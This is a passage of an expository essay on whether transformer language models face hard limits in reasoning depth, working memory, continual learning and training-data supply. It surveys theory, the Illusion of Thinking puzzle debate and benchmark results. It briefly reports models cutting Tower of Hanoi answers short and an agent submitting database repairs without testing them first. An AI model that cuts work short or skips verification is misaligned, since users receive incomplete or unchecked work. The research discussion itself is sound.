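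Claims about which problems lie outside TC0 rest on unproved assumptions. If TC0 is smaller than P, the class of tractable problems, then no transformer that answers immediately can solve every system of linear equations, however large. Most computer scientists expect that TC0 is smaller, but Kolaitis and Sengupta note that this is still an open question.

### Keeping track of five cups

A standard example, which *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) compares to the trick with cups and balls, is to follow objects as someone shuffles them. Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone swaps two at a time:

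| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 1 and 3 | C E B D A |
| 2 and 4 | C D B E A |

Following the four swaps in order takes four steps, but combining them in pairs is faster. Together, the first two swaps move the cup in position 2 to position 1, the cup in 5 to 2, and the cup in 1 to 5. The last two exchange the cups in positions 1 and 3, and those in 2 and 4. A network can work out both combinations in one round and combine the results in a second. Eight swaps take three rounds this way, and 1,024 take ten.

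The number of rounds still grows, and nobody has found a way to keep it fixed for five cups. If the order of the swaps didn't matter, counting them would be enough. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) explains that fixed-depth shortcuts exist for some kinds of shuffle, including all shuffles of four objects. Tracking the 120 arrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, as most experts believe, no transformer of fixed depth can track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps without writing anything down.

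This limit may be a long way off, because logarithms grow slowly. *T^2MLR* (2026) gives log₂ N layers, rounded up, as the shallowest known solution that a transformer can learn for N shuffles. By that count, 20 layers are enough for a million shuffles. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that depth growing with the logarithm of the input length is also enough to decide whether two points in a network are connected, another problem thought to be beyond any fixed depth.

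So the theorem gives little reason to expect a model with 96 layers to lose track after 50 swaps. Merrill and Sabharwal say that their bound applies to sufficiently long inputs and allows transformers to solve hard problems when the input is short. A model that fails on a short list probably does so for some other reason.

### What a chain of thought adds

Merrill and Sabharwal's first theorem doesn't cover models that read back their own output, as chatbots do. If a model writes down the order of the cups after every swap, it can work out each new order from the previous one and the latest swap. A few layers can do that, so the model can track a thousand swaps without extra depth if it writes out all thousand orders.

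Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power depends on the number of steps it writes:

| Steps written for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC0 |
| About log n | At most L, the problems solvable with memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of memory states can solve, including the five cups, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
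| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

The positive results assume an idealised kind of attention and a small change to the standard design. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a tighter bound for the second row, where a transformer with ordinary attention still can't solve problems outside TC0. A very short chain of thought therefore adds little or nothing.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved the result in the last row by showing that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. The transformer has nowhere to keep the tape, but its written steps can record each symbol the machine writes and each move it makes. The transformer adds up the moves to find which cell the machine is at, then looks back to the machine's last visit to that cell and reads what it wrote there. For example, a machine that starts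 at cell 0 and moves right, right and left is now at cell 1, which holds whatever it wrote there after its first move.

A chain of thought thus removes the limit in principle, but the chain may be impractically long. A method that takes n³ steps on an input of n tokens needs a trillion steps for 10,000 tokens. Writing one token per step, at 100 tokens a second, would take over 300 years.

A transformer can always solve more problems if it writes out more steps. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that n^1.01 steps solve some problems that n steps can't, and that the same holds from any higher starting point. They began with two known facts: a computer can imitate t written steps in at most about t³ steps of its own, and a transformer can imitate t computer steps in about t written steps. Computers can solve more problems when they have more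 time, so t⁹ written steps solve more problems than t.

Le and colleagues padded inputs with filler symbols to narrow that gap, since padding allows a transformer more steps for the same underlying problem. If n^1.01 steps could solve no more problems than n steps, padding would extend this equality to higher and higher powers until it contradicted the result for t⁹. Some problems can therefore be solved in n^1.01 steps but not in n, though the proof doesn't identify any that people care about.

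Some familiar tasks also have a known minimum length for the chain of thought, but it depends on the details of the model. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) studies transformers whose attention picks out a single position instead of averaging over many. According to *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), its results show that parity, multiplication and finding a median all need a chain of thought whose length grows at least in proportion to the input's. A transformer that does average can solve everything in TC0, including parity, without a chain of thought, given slowly growing precision and enough numbers per token.

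Transformers can also add steps without writing them out. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that such a network can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can do in the same number of rounds. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes a model that passes information from one token's calculation to the next. In that paper's experiments, a two-layer model of this kind, trained sequentially, learned to track five objects at every length in its training range. But sequential training gives up the parallel processing that makes transformers efficient to train.

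### Whether training finds the procedure

These theorems concern what a network can express, meaning what it can compute with some setting of its parameters. Training still has to find that setting, and even then the network may make mistakes when it carries out a long procedure.

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that ordinary step-by-step training can teach a one-layer transformer to use a chain of thought to track shuffled objects, a task believed to lie outside TC0. The mathematical structure of the shuffles determines how far the skill extends beyond the lengths seen in training.

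Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, found a limit on extending a skill to longer inputs. They assumed an idealised form of training in which the learner sees every example up to some length and prefers simple solutions. For models with a fixed vocabulary and standard ways of marking positions, they proved that any procedure guaranteed to carry over to longer inputs can solve only problems in TC0, even with a chain of thought. A model might therefore learn to follow five cups through 50 swaps and fail at 500, even though other parameter settings would handle both.

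Kraus and colleagues trace the problem partly to how a model looks up earlier values. The model must find the most recent of the many values it has written for a variable, and a method learned on short chains tends to fail on long ones. They propose recording changes instead of values. Suppose a variable starts at 0 and the record reads "0 to 1, 1 to 0, 0 to 1". It has changed to 1 twice and away from 1 once, so it must now be 1. The model only has to count entries, which attention does well.

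They also give every memory location its own label, which requires a vocabulary that grows with the problem. With both changes, they proved that a transformer can learn to imitate any Turing machine in a way that extends to longer inputs. In their experiments, small transformers trained from scratch failed on longer versions of parity, logical formulas and shuffling, and the new formats helped. The formats also improved the results of existing language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A failure to generalise can therefore come from how a model writes its steps, which can be changed without a new kind of network.

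### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published what many readers took as experimental evidence of a ceiling. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. They used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
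|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker jumping | Make n red and n blue checkers change sides in a row with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for n = 3 |
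| Blocks world | Rearrange n blocks into a given stack | Roughly proportional to n |

The researchers compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its long chain of thought, and did the same with the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 and V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek model. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Each model had 25 attempts at each size, and an attempt failed if it included a single illegal move.

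On small puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, which varied with the model and the puzzle, accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero for both kinds. Just before that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods might be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

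The Tower of Hanoi caused most of the argument. To move the largest disc, a player must first move all the smaller ones out of the way, then move them all again to put them back on top. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. Five discs take 31 moves, eight take 255, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767.

Each move in the shortest solution is easy to work out. To find which disc to move on move k, count how many times 2 divides k and add 1. Move 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, so it moves disc 3. The TC0 theorem can't explain the failures, because the models could write these moves one at a time.

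### Objections and replies

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that large Hanoi solutions don't fit within the token limit. At about 10 tokens a move, twelve discs need some 41,000 tokens, thirteen need 82,000 and fifteen need 328,000. A model limited to 64,000 tokens could not have written out the thirteen- or fifteen-disc solution, however well it reasoned. Shojaee and colleagues accepted the concern about large puzzles and dropped those with more than twelve discs from their revised paper.

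But the models failed well before they ran out of space. R1 solved eight discs in 18% of attempts and nine in none, and nine discs need only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen, who corrected an overestimate of the tokens needed in an early version of the comment, suggested that the models deliberately cut their answers short. In one replication, a model wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Cutting an answer short would explain an incomplete list, but not a wrong move early in it. With eight discs, the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. A model that wrote out the list without working through it might make such mistakes, but it would still have failed the task.

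Lawsen's other main objection was that some of the river crossings were impossible. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, there is no solution, so models were marked wrong for failing to find one. This was a serious error, and Shojaee and colleagues now report only crossings with fewer than six pairs. They point out that most models already failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves.

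Their strongest reply is that the models did no better when the prompt included the procedure. For the Tower of Hanoi, this is good evidence that the models have trouble carrying out steps, because the procedure determines every move. However, the models had probably already learned this famous procedure, so including it in the prompt may not have helped.

Shojaee and colleagues replied that providing a procedure also didn't help with checker jumping, a less familiar puzzle. But that procedure was a search, which tries possible moves and backs up after a dead end. A model following it still had to find the solution, so this result is weaker evidence about execution.

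In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles. The models still failed at around eight discs when asked for the Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, so output limits were not the whole explanation. However, when the researchers used only solvable river crossings, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. Large crossings can be easier than small ones. If the boat holds four, two pairs can cross and one pair can return until everyone is across.

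### How small errors add up

A sudden drop in accuracy doesn't require a sudden loss of ability. Suppose a system gets each Hanoi move right 99.5% of the time, never corrects a mistake, and is equally reliable on every move of every puzzle. Its chance of a perfect solution is 0.995 multiplied by itself once for each move:

| Discs | Moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 6 | 63 | 73% |
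| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

Each extra disc doubles the number of chances to go wrong, and that alone would make a graph of these figures look like a collapse. If the system's accuracy on each move improved to 99.95%, it would solve the ten-disc puzzle about 60% of the time.

This explains only part of what Shojaee and colleagues found. At a constant error rate, the first mistake should come no earlier in a larger puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but went wrong before move 50 with twelve, so its reliability must have varied with the size of the puzzle. In the three-pair river crossing, the first mistake came as early as move 4, too soon to be explained by a small chance of error at each move adding up over a long solution. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few such crossings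 in their training data, which would mean they had not learned to solve the puzzle rather than that they made errors in carrying out a known solution.

They also ruled out random token choice as the cause of the errors. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so a long answer gives them many chances to pick a bad one. When R1 always took the most probable token, it did slightly worse, failing completely at eight discs instead of nine.

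### Programs and voting

Lawsen asked several models to write a program that solves the fifteen-disc puzzle rather than list the moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials to give precise figures, but the result is plausible because the program is only a few lines long and appears in many textbooks.

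For that reason, Shojaee and colleagues reply that such a test reveals little about reasoning. They compare it to letting a student use software in an exam on integration. The comparison is fair if the aim is to find out what the model can do by itself. But a program that the harness could run would be enough for an employer who only needed the 32,767 correct moves.

A harness can also make a model more reliable without a program that solves the whole puzzle. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues built a system that asked a language model for one Tower of Hanoi move at a time. It gave the model the current position and the procedure, and chose each move by a vote among several answers. The system completed the twenty-disc puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

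Voting works because independent mistakes rarely coincide. If each answer is wrong one time in 200, a majority of three is wrong about once in 13,000. Voting helps much less when the answers tend to share a mistake, as they might with a misunderstood rule. The method also needs a task that a person or the model can divide into small steps.

Shojaee and colleagues didn't test people, so their results don't show that the models were below human level. At one move a second, a person would need about nine hours to solve the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen discs, and would probably make a mistake. If models still made more mistakes per step than people with the same time and notes, even after developers had changed the training and the format of the written steps, that would be evidence of a binding limit on reliability.

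## Limited working memory and no lasting learning after training

Human level here means doing a job as well as a person who has been in it for several months. One possible limit is how much text a model can use at once, which people often compare to human working memory. A chain of thought lets a model keep intermediate results, but only until the context window fills up or the conversation ends. A second possible limit is that using a model doesn't normally change its parameters, so it loses what it picked up in a conversation unless someone saves that information and feeds it back in.

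### What it costs to keep text in view

In each layer, a transformer calculates two lists of numbers for every token, called the key and the value. When the model processes later tokens, it uses the key to calculate how much weight to give the earlier token, and the value is the information that attention passes on. Neither list changes once calculated, so the computer stores both for as long as the token stays in the context window.

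In GPT-3, each key or value is a list of 12,288 numbers. With 96 layers, one token needs 2 × 96 × 12,288 = 2,359,296 stored numbers, or about 4.7 megabytes at two bytes per number. A full window of 2,048 tokens takes 9.7 gigabytes. The parameters take up 350 gigabytes, and beyond about 74,000 tokens the stored keys and values would exceed that.

Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) treats this growth as a reason to move information out of the context and into the parameters. But the memory needed per token depends on the model's design. The largest Llama 3.1 model has more layers than GPT-3, but it needs only about half a megabyte per token because groups of its attention calculations share keys and values. Its stored keys and values would take up more memory than its parameters only after about 1.6 million tokens.

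The amount of calculation grows faster than the storage. Each new token must be compared with every earlier one, so a text of n tokens requires about n²/2 comparisons in each attention calculation. Going from 2,048 tokens to a million multiplies the length by about 490 and the comparisons by about 240,000. Developers have either done the extra computation or found ways to avoid some of it. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, several models now have windows of one to two million tokens. So far, the extra computation has made long contexts expensive but has not capped their length.

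### The n-back tests on ChatGPT

A model may make poor use of the text in its context window. *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (Gong, Wan and Wang, 2024) tested this with the n-back task, which psychologists use to measure working memory in people. Letters appear one at a time, and the participant reports when the current letter matches the one n steps earlier. In the sequence B, K, B, the second B is a match if n is 2.

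They gave GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, 50 sequences of 24 letters for each n from 1 to 3. A third of the letters were matches, so a model that never reported one would still be right two thirds of the time. For this reason, they scored it with a measure called d′:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the proportion of matches that the model catches, F is the proportion of non-matches that it wrongly reports as matches, and z converts each proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. A model that catches 69% of the matches and wrongly reports 31% of the non-matches has a d′ of about 1, the level Gong and colleagues chose to mark a model's capacity.

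GPT-3.5's d′ fell to about 1 when n was 3. People's performance also drops sharply at that point, and the researchers suggested that the model's architecture might impose a fundamental limit similar to the human one. But GPT-4, also a transformer, did far better in the same study, which counts against this explanation. The researchers didn't look for GPT-4's limit because the model cost too much to run.

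The resemblance to people is also superficial. A person doing the task has to remember the last few letters because the screen no longer shows them. GPT-3.5 still had the earlier letters in its context window, which could hold far more than 24 of them, so its difficulty must have been in picking out the right one.

### Finding things in a million tokens

Newer tests make the same demand on a much larger scale. In NoLiMa, which Ali Modarressi and colleagues published in 2025, the question shares no keywords with the sentence that answers it. For example, a model asked which character has been to Dresden must find a sentence about someone who lives next to the Semper Opera House. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of the length it could accept. Most other models' scores fell by more than half.

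In another test, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, and the model must repeat the reply to one of them, such as the third poem about tapirs. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on a version with about a million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released less than five months earlier, had scored 18.5%. These are the company's own figures, and the test measures finding a passage, which is easier than working out what many passages imply together. But such a large gain without a new kind of network suggests that the earlier failures came more from training than from any fixed limit on memory.

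Models also have to ignore what doesn't matter. *When Memories Get Good* describes showing two models a note about apples at the start of unrelated conversations. Claude ignored the note, while the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing it up. The essay predicts that during 2026 and 2027, steady improvement of this kind will make notes and long contexts quite useful as a substitute for learning.

### Patel and Lambert on learning at work

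The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel thinks the lack of lasting learning is the main reason companies haven't replaced more of their staff with language models. In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he wrote that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get the models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated their work five out of ten. They improved as he corrected them but lost those improvements when the session ended, while his human editors kept getting better.

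Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt, then sending in a new student with written notes on what went wrong. No student would play well on the first try, however good the notes became. He saw a similar problem when a coding tool summarised a long session to save space. The tool sometimes undid an improvement that he and the model had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

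Patel gave another example in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). A biologist told an AI researcher that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. The researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argued that nobody would build one training programme for the way a particular laboratory prepares its slides and another for the next small task, whereas a person picks up many such skills without anyone planning it.

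Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replied in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that Patel wants models to learn the way people do, but that they don't need to. Human work takes a lot of context, and Lambert thinks models are getting much better at using it. He expects larger and better systems to eventually do something indistinguishable from human learning without a breakthrough in how models learn, though he accepts that the process will be different.

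The saxophone example overstates the problem for models. Playing an instrument depends on control of the fingers and breath, which is very difficult to put into words, while much office work already consists of text. A model can also have full records of earlier attempts in its context, whereas Patel's students get only notes. And it starts with a great deal of relevant training, unlike someone who has never touched a saxophone. The macrophage example is stronger because the skill is visual, local and too small to justify a project of its own.

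The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt took a position between the two in a comment on Patel's essay. He thinks people mostly learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning, the method that trains models with rewards. In his view, models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but both are differences of degree. He thinks ordinary further training would probably fix the problems with Patel's transcripts, but that no company had yet made this easy to do.

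### Why new learning erases old

Continued training can help a model keep what it learns, but it can also cause catastrophic forgetting, the sudden loss of earlier abilities when training on something new changes the parameters they depend on. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to other numbers, then to add two, and it quickly lost its ability to add one.

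A network with only two parameters can show why. Suppose its output is a × (first input) + b × (second input), and both parameters start at 0:

| Training so far | a | b | Output for (1, 1), should be 2 | Output for (1, 0), should be 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Then second example only | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Then both, in alternation | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

Training on the second example raises a from 1 to 3 because that example contains no information about the first one's dependence on a. The network can produce both answers, as the last row shows, but finding parameters that do so requires going back to the first example.

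Mixing old examples with new ones is called rehearsal. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) cites experiments in which rehearsal preserved a language model's earlier abilities and leaving it out caused catastrophic forgetting. Developers can therefore update a model without starting again, but they have to keep a sample of the old data and use computing power to train on it. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls the problem "totally curable" with ideas behind his own algorithm. He and Khurram Javed want to build a trillion-parameter system on those ideas but have not yet done so.

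### Notes, adapters and memory modules

The simplest remedy is to leave the parameters unchanged and have the harness save notes or records of past work for the model to read later. If the saved material doesn't all fit in the context window, a search program selects what seems relevant, which is called retrieval. This doesn't overwrite anything the model learned earlier, but the model gains only from what the notes contain and the search finds.

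Developers can also freeze the original parameters and train a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, does this by adding the product of two thin tables to a large table of parameters. A typical table in GPT-3 has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million entries. If the thin tables are 32 entries wide, they have about 786,000 entries between them, 0.5% of the original. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. According to Transformer, adapters work for small updates but can't handle large changes in skill.

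More ambitious designs update part of the network during use. Google's Titans has a small memory module that changes its own parameters when it receives unexpected input, while the main model stays frozen. Google's Nested Learning gives a network some parameters that change quickly and others that change slowly. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning was probably just making the model "forget a little bit less". The test model had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and Google didn't test whether it could acquire new skills in realistic settings. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) trains a model to choose how to write each new text into its own parameters, using a reward based on both what it learns and what it forgets.

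Changing the main parameters for each customer also makes a model less efficient to run. A chip has to read the parameters from memory to produce a token, and one reading can serve thousands of conversations at once if they all use the same parameters. Patel estimates in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that the only user of a personalised model might get less than a hundredth of the usual output from the same computing power. A large company could share its own version among thousands of employees, and small adapters largely avoid the problem.

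### Context against parameters on the same tasks

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared these approaches directly. They took a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, and gave it 109 tasks in four settings: fixing bugs in one code repository, managing files through apps, measuring temperatures in a simulated laboratory and repairing queries to one database. They scored the model's attempts at each task before it could learn anything from that task, so an improvement had to come from earlier ones. The table gives the success rates for the best method of each type on average:

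| | Code | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Updated parameters | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Past successes in context | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Both | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

A frozen model can therefore get much better at a particular kind of work just by reading its own past attempts, which supports Lambert's view. Because of this reading, the model spent less time looking up things it already had in its records, but it also increasingly submitted database repairs without running a query first. When Mirtaheri and colleagues also updated the parameters with rewards for success, the model went back to checking its work. A different way of updating the parameters, in which the model learned from a copy of itself that had seen the feedback, lowered the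 average to 27.1% when used alone.

Each setting had only 21 to 44 tasks, whereas Patel's argument is about months of experience, by which time the records would no longer fit in the context window. Updating the parameters did better than supplying past successes only on the database, which had the most tasks, and only by 0.4 percentage points. That fits the idea that parameters matter more over longer periods, but such a small difference in one setting is very weak evidence.

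*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses tasks closer to a real job. Professionals wrote 120 series of five assignments, with each assignment building on the earlier ones. In one series, a chip engineer compares two versions of a processor, diagnoses a fault, adapts the repairs, reviews security and writes a notice to customers. The models' weights stayed fixed, but the models could keep notes and reusable procedures. With feedback and a second try at each assignment, the best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the series.

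This is far below what a dependable colleague would achieve, but it doesn't measure learning cleanly. A system that fails one assignment gets no credit for the rest of the series, and it may have failed because the work was hard, not because it had learned nothing from earlier assignments. In *Beyond Static Intelligence*, Asawa (2026) argues for measuring improvement through experience separately from the ability a system starts with. His benchmark compares each system with the same model without its accumulated experience, a comparison that Mirtaheri and colleagues adopted.

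### How far off a new method might be

Patel argues that models need a new way of learning, but in 2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfactory solution to continual learning during 2026, but in August of that year Patel was still writing about it as something yet to come.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that needing a new method wouldn't put human-level AI far in the future. He relies on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they have lasted already. In one version, something that has lasted T years has a T/(T + t) chance of lasting at least another t years. Transformers date from 2017, so T is 9. The chance that they go another three years without an equally important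 successor is therefore 9/12, which leaves a 25% chance of a successor in that time. The chance of one within nine years is 50%. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the same calculation gives a 25% chance within a little over five years.

He adds that a new method would spread quickly, because the computing power to run it on a large scale already exists. He also thinks companies have little reason to look hard for one while larger language models keep improving. If the improvement stopped, companies would try the many proposals already available.

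The rule uses no information about AI, and its estimates can be far off. Alexander's own list of landmarks has nothing between the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and deep learning in 2010. Someone applying the rule in 1976 would have expected the next landmark by about 1985, with only a 21% chance that it would take until 2010 or later. Events with a 21% chance happen often, so this doesn't refute the rule, but it shows how wide a range of outcomes the estimate allows.

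A more serious problem is that the next big advance may not provide lasting learning. Alexander's list also includes training chatbots on human feedback in 2022 and chains of thought in 2024. Both were important, but models' parameters still stayed fixed after training. His calculation gives the chance of any advance of a certain size, so the chance of one that provides lasting learning must be lower.

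A commenter on Astral Codex Ten cited the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that a system trained to imitate people can't become a continual learner. Another replied that developers already train models in other ways, such as rewarding correct answers, and that Byrnes doubts a modified form of that training could work but doesn't rule it out. A third objected that even a successful method might be too slow to use. If a person needs five to ten demonstrations of a task, a system that learns a hundred times more slowly would need 500 to 1,000.

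Many copies of a model could make up for slow learning by pooling their experience. A reader of *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* suggested that tens of thousands of copies might master a job faster than a person does, even if they needed a thousand times as much data. Pooling works for jobs that exist in thousands of places. It wouldn't help with work on one laboratory's slides, and the same reader pointed out that a thousand copies couldn't each learn from a different war.

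### Telling a ceiling from a higher cost

An experiment could settle whether a system cannot accumulate skill or just needs more practice. People and AI systems would do the same long series of tasks, with the same feedback, in a job that no training data covers, such as running a made-up company with its own software, rules and customers. As in the study by Mirtaheri and colleagues, each task would be scored before any learning on it, and one copy of each system would have its memory wiped after every task. That copy's scores would show whether later tasks were easier.

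The series would have to be long, as these invented success rates show:

| Tasks completed | Person | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 100 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 52% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 52% | 90% |

After 100 tasks, the two systems look the same. After 10,000, System B has caught up with the person, though it needed ten times as much practice, while System A has stopped improving. Researchers would then give System A a larger context, better retrieval, parameter updates and more computing power for each task. If it stayed near 52% despite these changes, that would be good evidence of a ceiling for that kind of system. Researchers should also repeat the earliest tasks periodically to check whether new skills had replaced old ones.

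The result should report the computing power and the feedback a system needs separately, because a company can buy more computing power but often can't get more feedback. A system that needs a hundred times as much calculation to learn from each correction might still be cheaper than an employee. But a system that needs 10,000 corrections from a manager who gives five a day would take about eight years to learn the job.

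## The finite stock of human text

The supply of text for training language models is limited. People wrote most of it, and developers have been using more of it every year. Human level here means doing written work, such as answering questions, programming and proving theorems, as well as people who do it for a living. A shortage of text would keep models below that level only if they needed more text than exists to reach it and developers found no substitute.

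### Counting the web

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known forecast of when the text will run out. The researchers worked with Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, and revised the paper in 2024. In a summary of the revision with the same title (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), they estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% chance that it is between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion.

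One estimate starts from Google's index, which the researchers estimated at 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, which makes roughly 440 trillion tokens. Varying each figure over its plausible range gave a median of 510 trillion. As a check, the researchers also estimated how much text people upload each year and added up the years, which gave 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, including pages that search engines can't reach.

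Much of this text is useless for training. Developers get better models if they throw away duplicates, advertising and gibberish. Villalobos and colleagues judged from published experiments that 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is worth keeping. But developers can also train a model on the same text more than once, and the researchers counted this as multiplying the stock by two to five. If 20% of the text is usable and repetition triples the effective amount, 510 trillion tokens become 306 trillion.

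### Projecting demand

Training sets for language models grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year between 2010 and 2024, and the largest in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens. One of the two projections in the paper continues this trend. The other allows for limits on chips, electricity and money. It takes a forecast of the computing power C for the largest training run and assumes developers follow Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Since C is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the number of tokens is the square root of 20C/6. For 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, that is about 400 trillion tokens.

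Villalobos and colleagues weighted the projections equally and got a median date of 2028 for full use of the stock, with an 80% chance that the date would fall between 2026 and 2032. The range can be this narrow despite tenfold uncertainty about the size of the stock because, if demand grows 2.4 times a year, a stock ten times as large lasts only about two and a half years longer.

The date depends more on how much text developers choose to use per parameter. A small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run than a larger one of the same quality, so companies often exceed Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, over 200 per parameter. If everyone used five times Chinchilla's ratio, the stock would run out in 2027, and at a hundred times the ratio it would have run out in 2025.

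The 2022 version of the forecast predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It estimated the stock at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that roughly half had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages can be better for training than curated collections, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Experiments also showed that models can benefit from training on the same text several times. In April 2024 Meta released Llama 3, whose training set was one and a half times the size of the entire stock estimated in 2022. The revised forecast may contain similar mistakes that make its estimate too high or too low.

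### Training sets in late 2026

Epoch AI's list of training sets runs to August 2025. For later models, DeepSeek reports more than 32 trillion training tokens for its V4 series, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives 33 trillion for the larger model. The highest recent figure from a developer is in Xiaomi's *MiMo V2.5*, though the model it describes also handles images, video and sound. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro* gives a lower figure for a model with over three times as many parameters.

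| Model | Year | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 2025 | 36 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 2026 | 48 trillion |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (Xiaomi) | 2026 | 27 trillion |

Qwen3 came out a year after Llama 3 and was trained on 2.4 times as many tokens, matching the trend. At that rate, training sets would have passed 120 trillion tokens by the autumn of 2026, but the highest of these later figures is 48 trillion. If growth of 2.4 times a year resumed from there, training sets would reach 300 trillion tokens in late 2028, close to the median forecast. At the slower rate since Qwen3, they would reach it in the mid-2030s.

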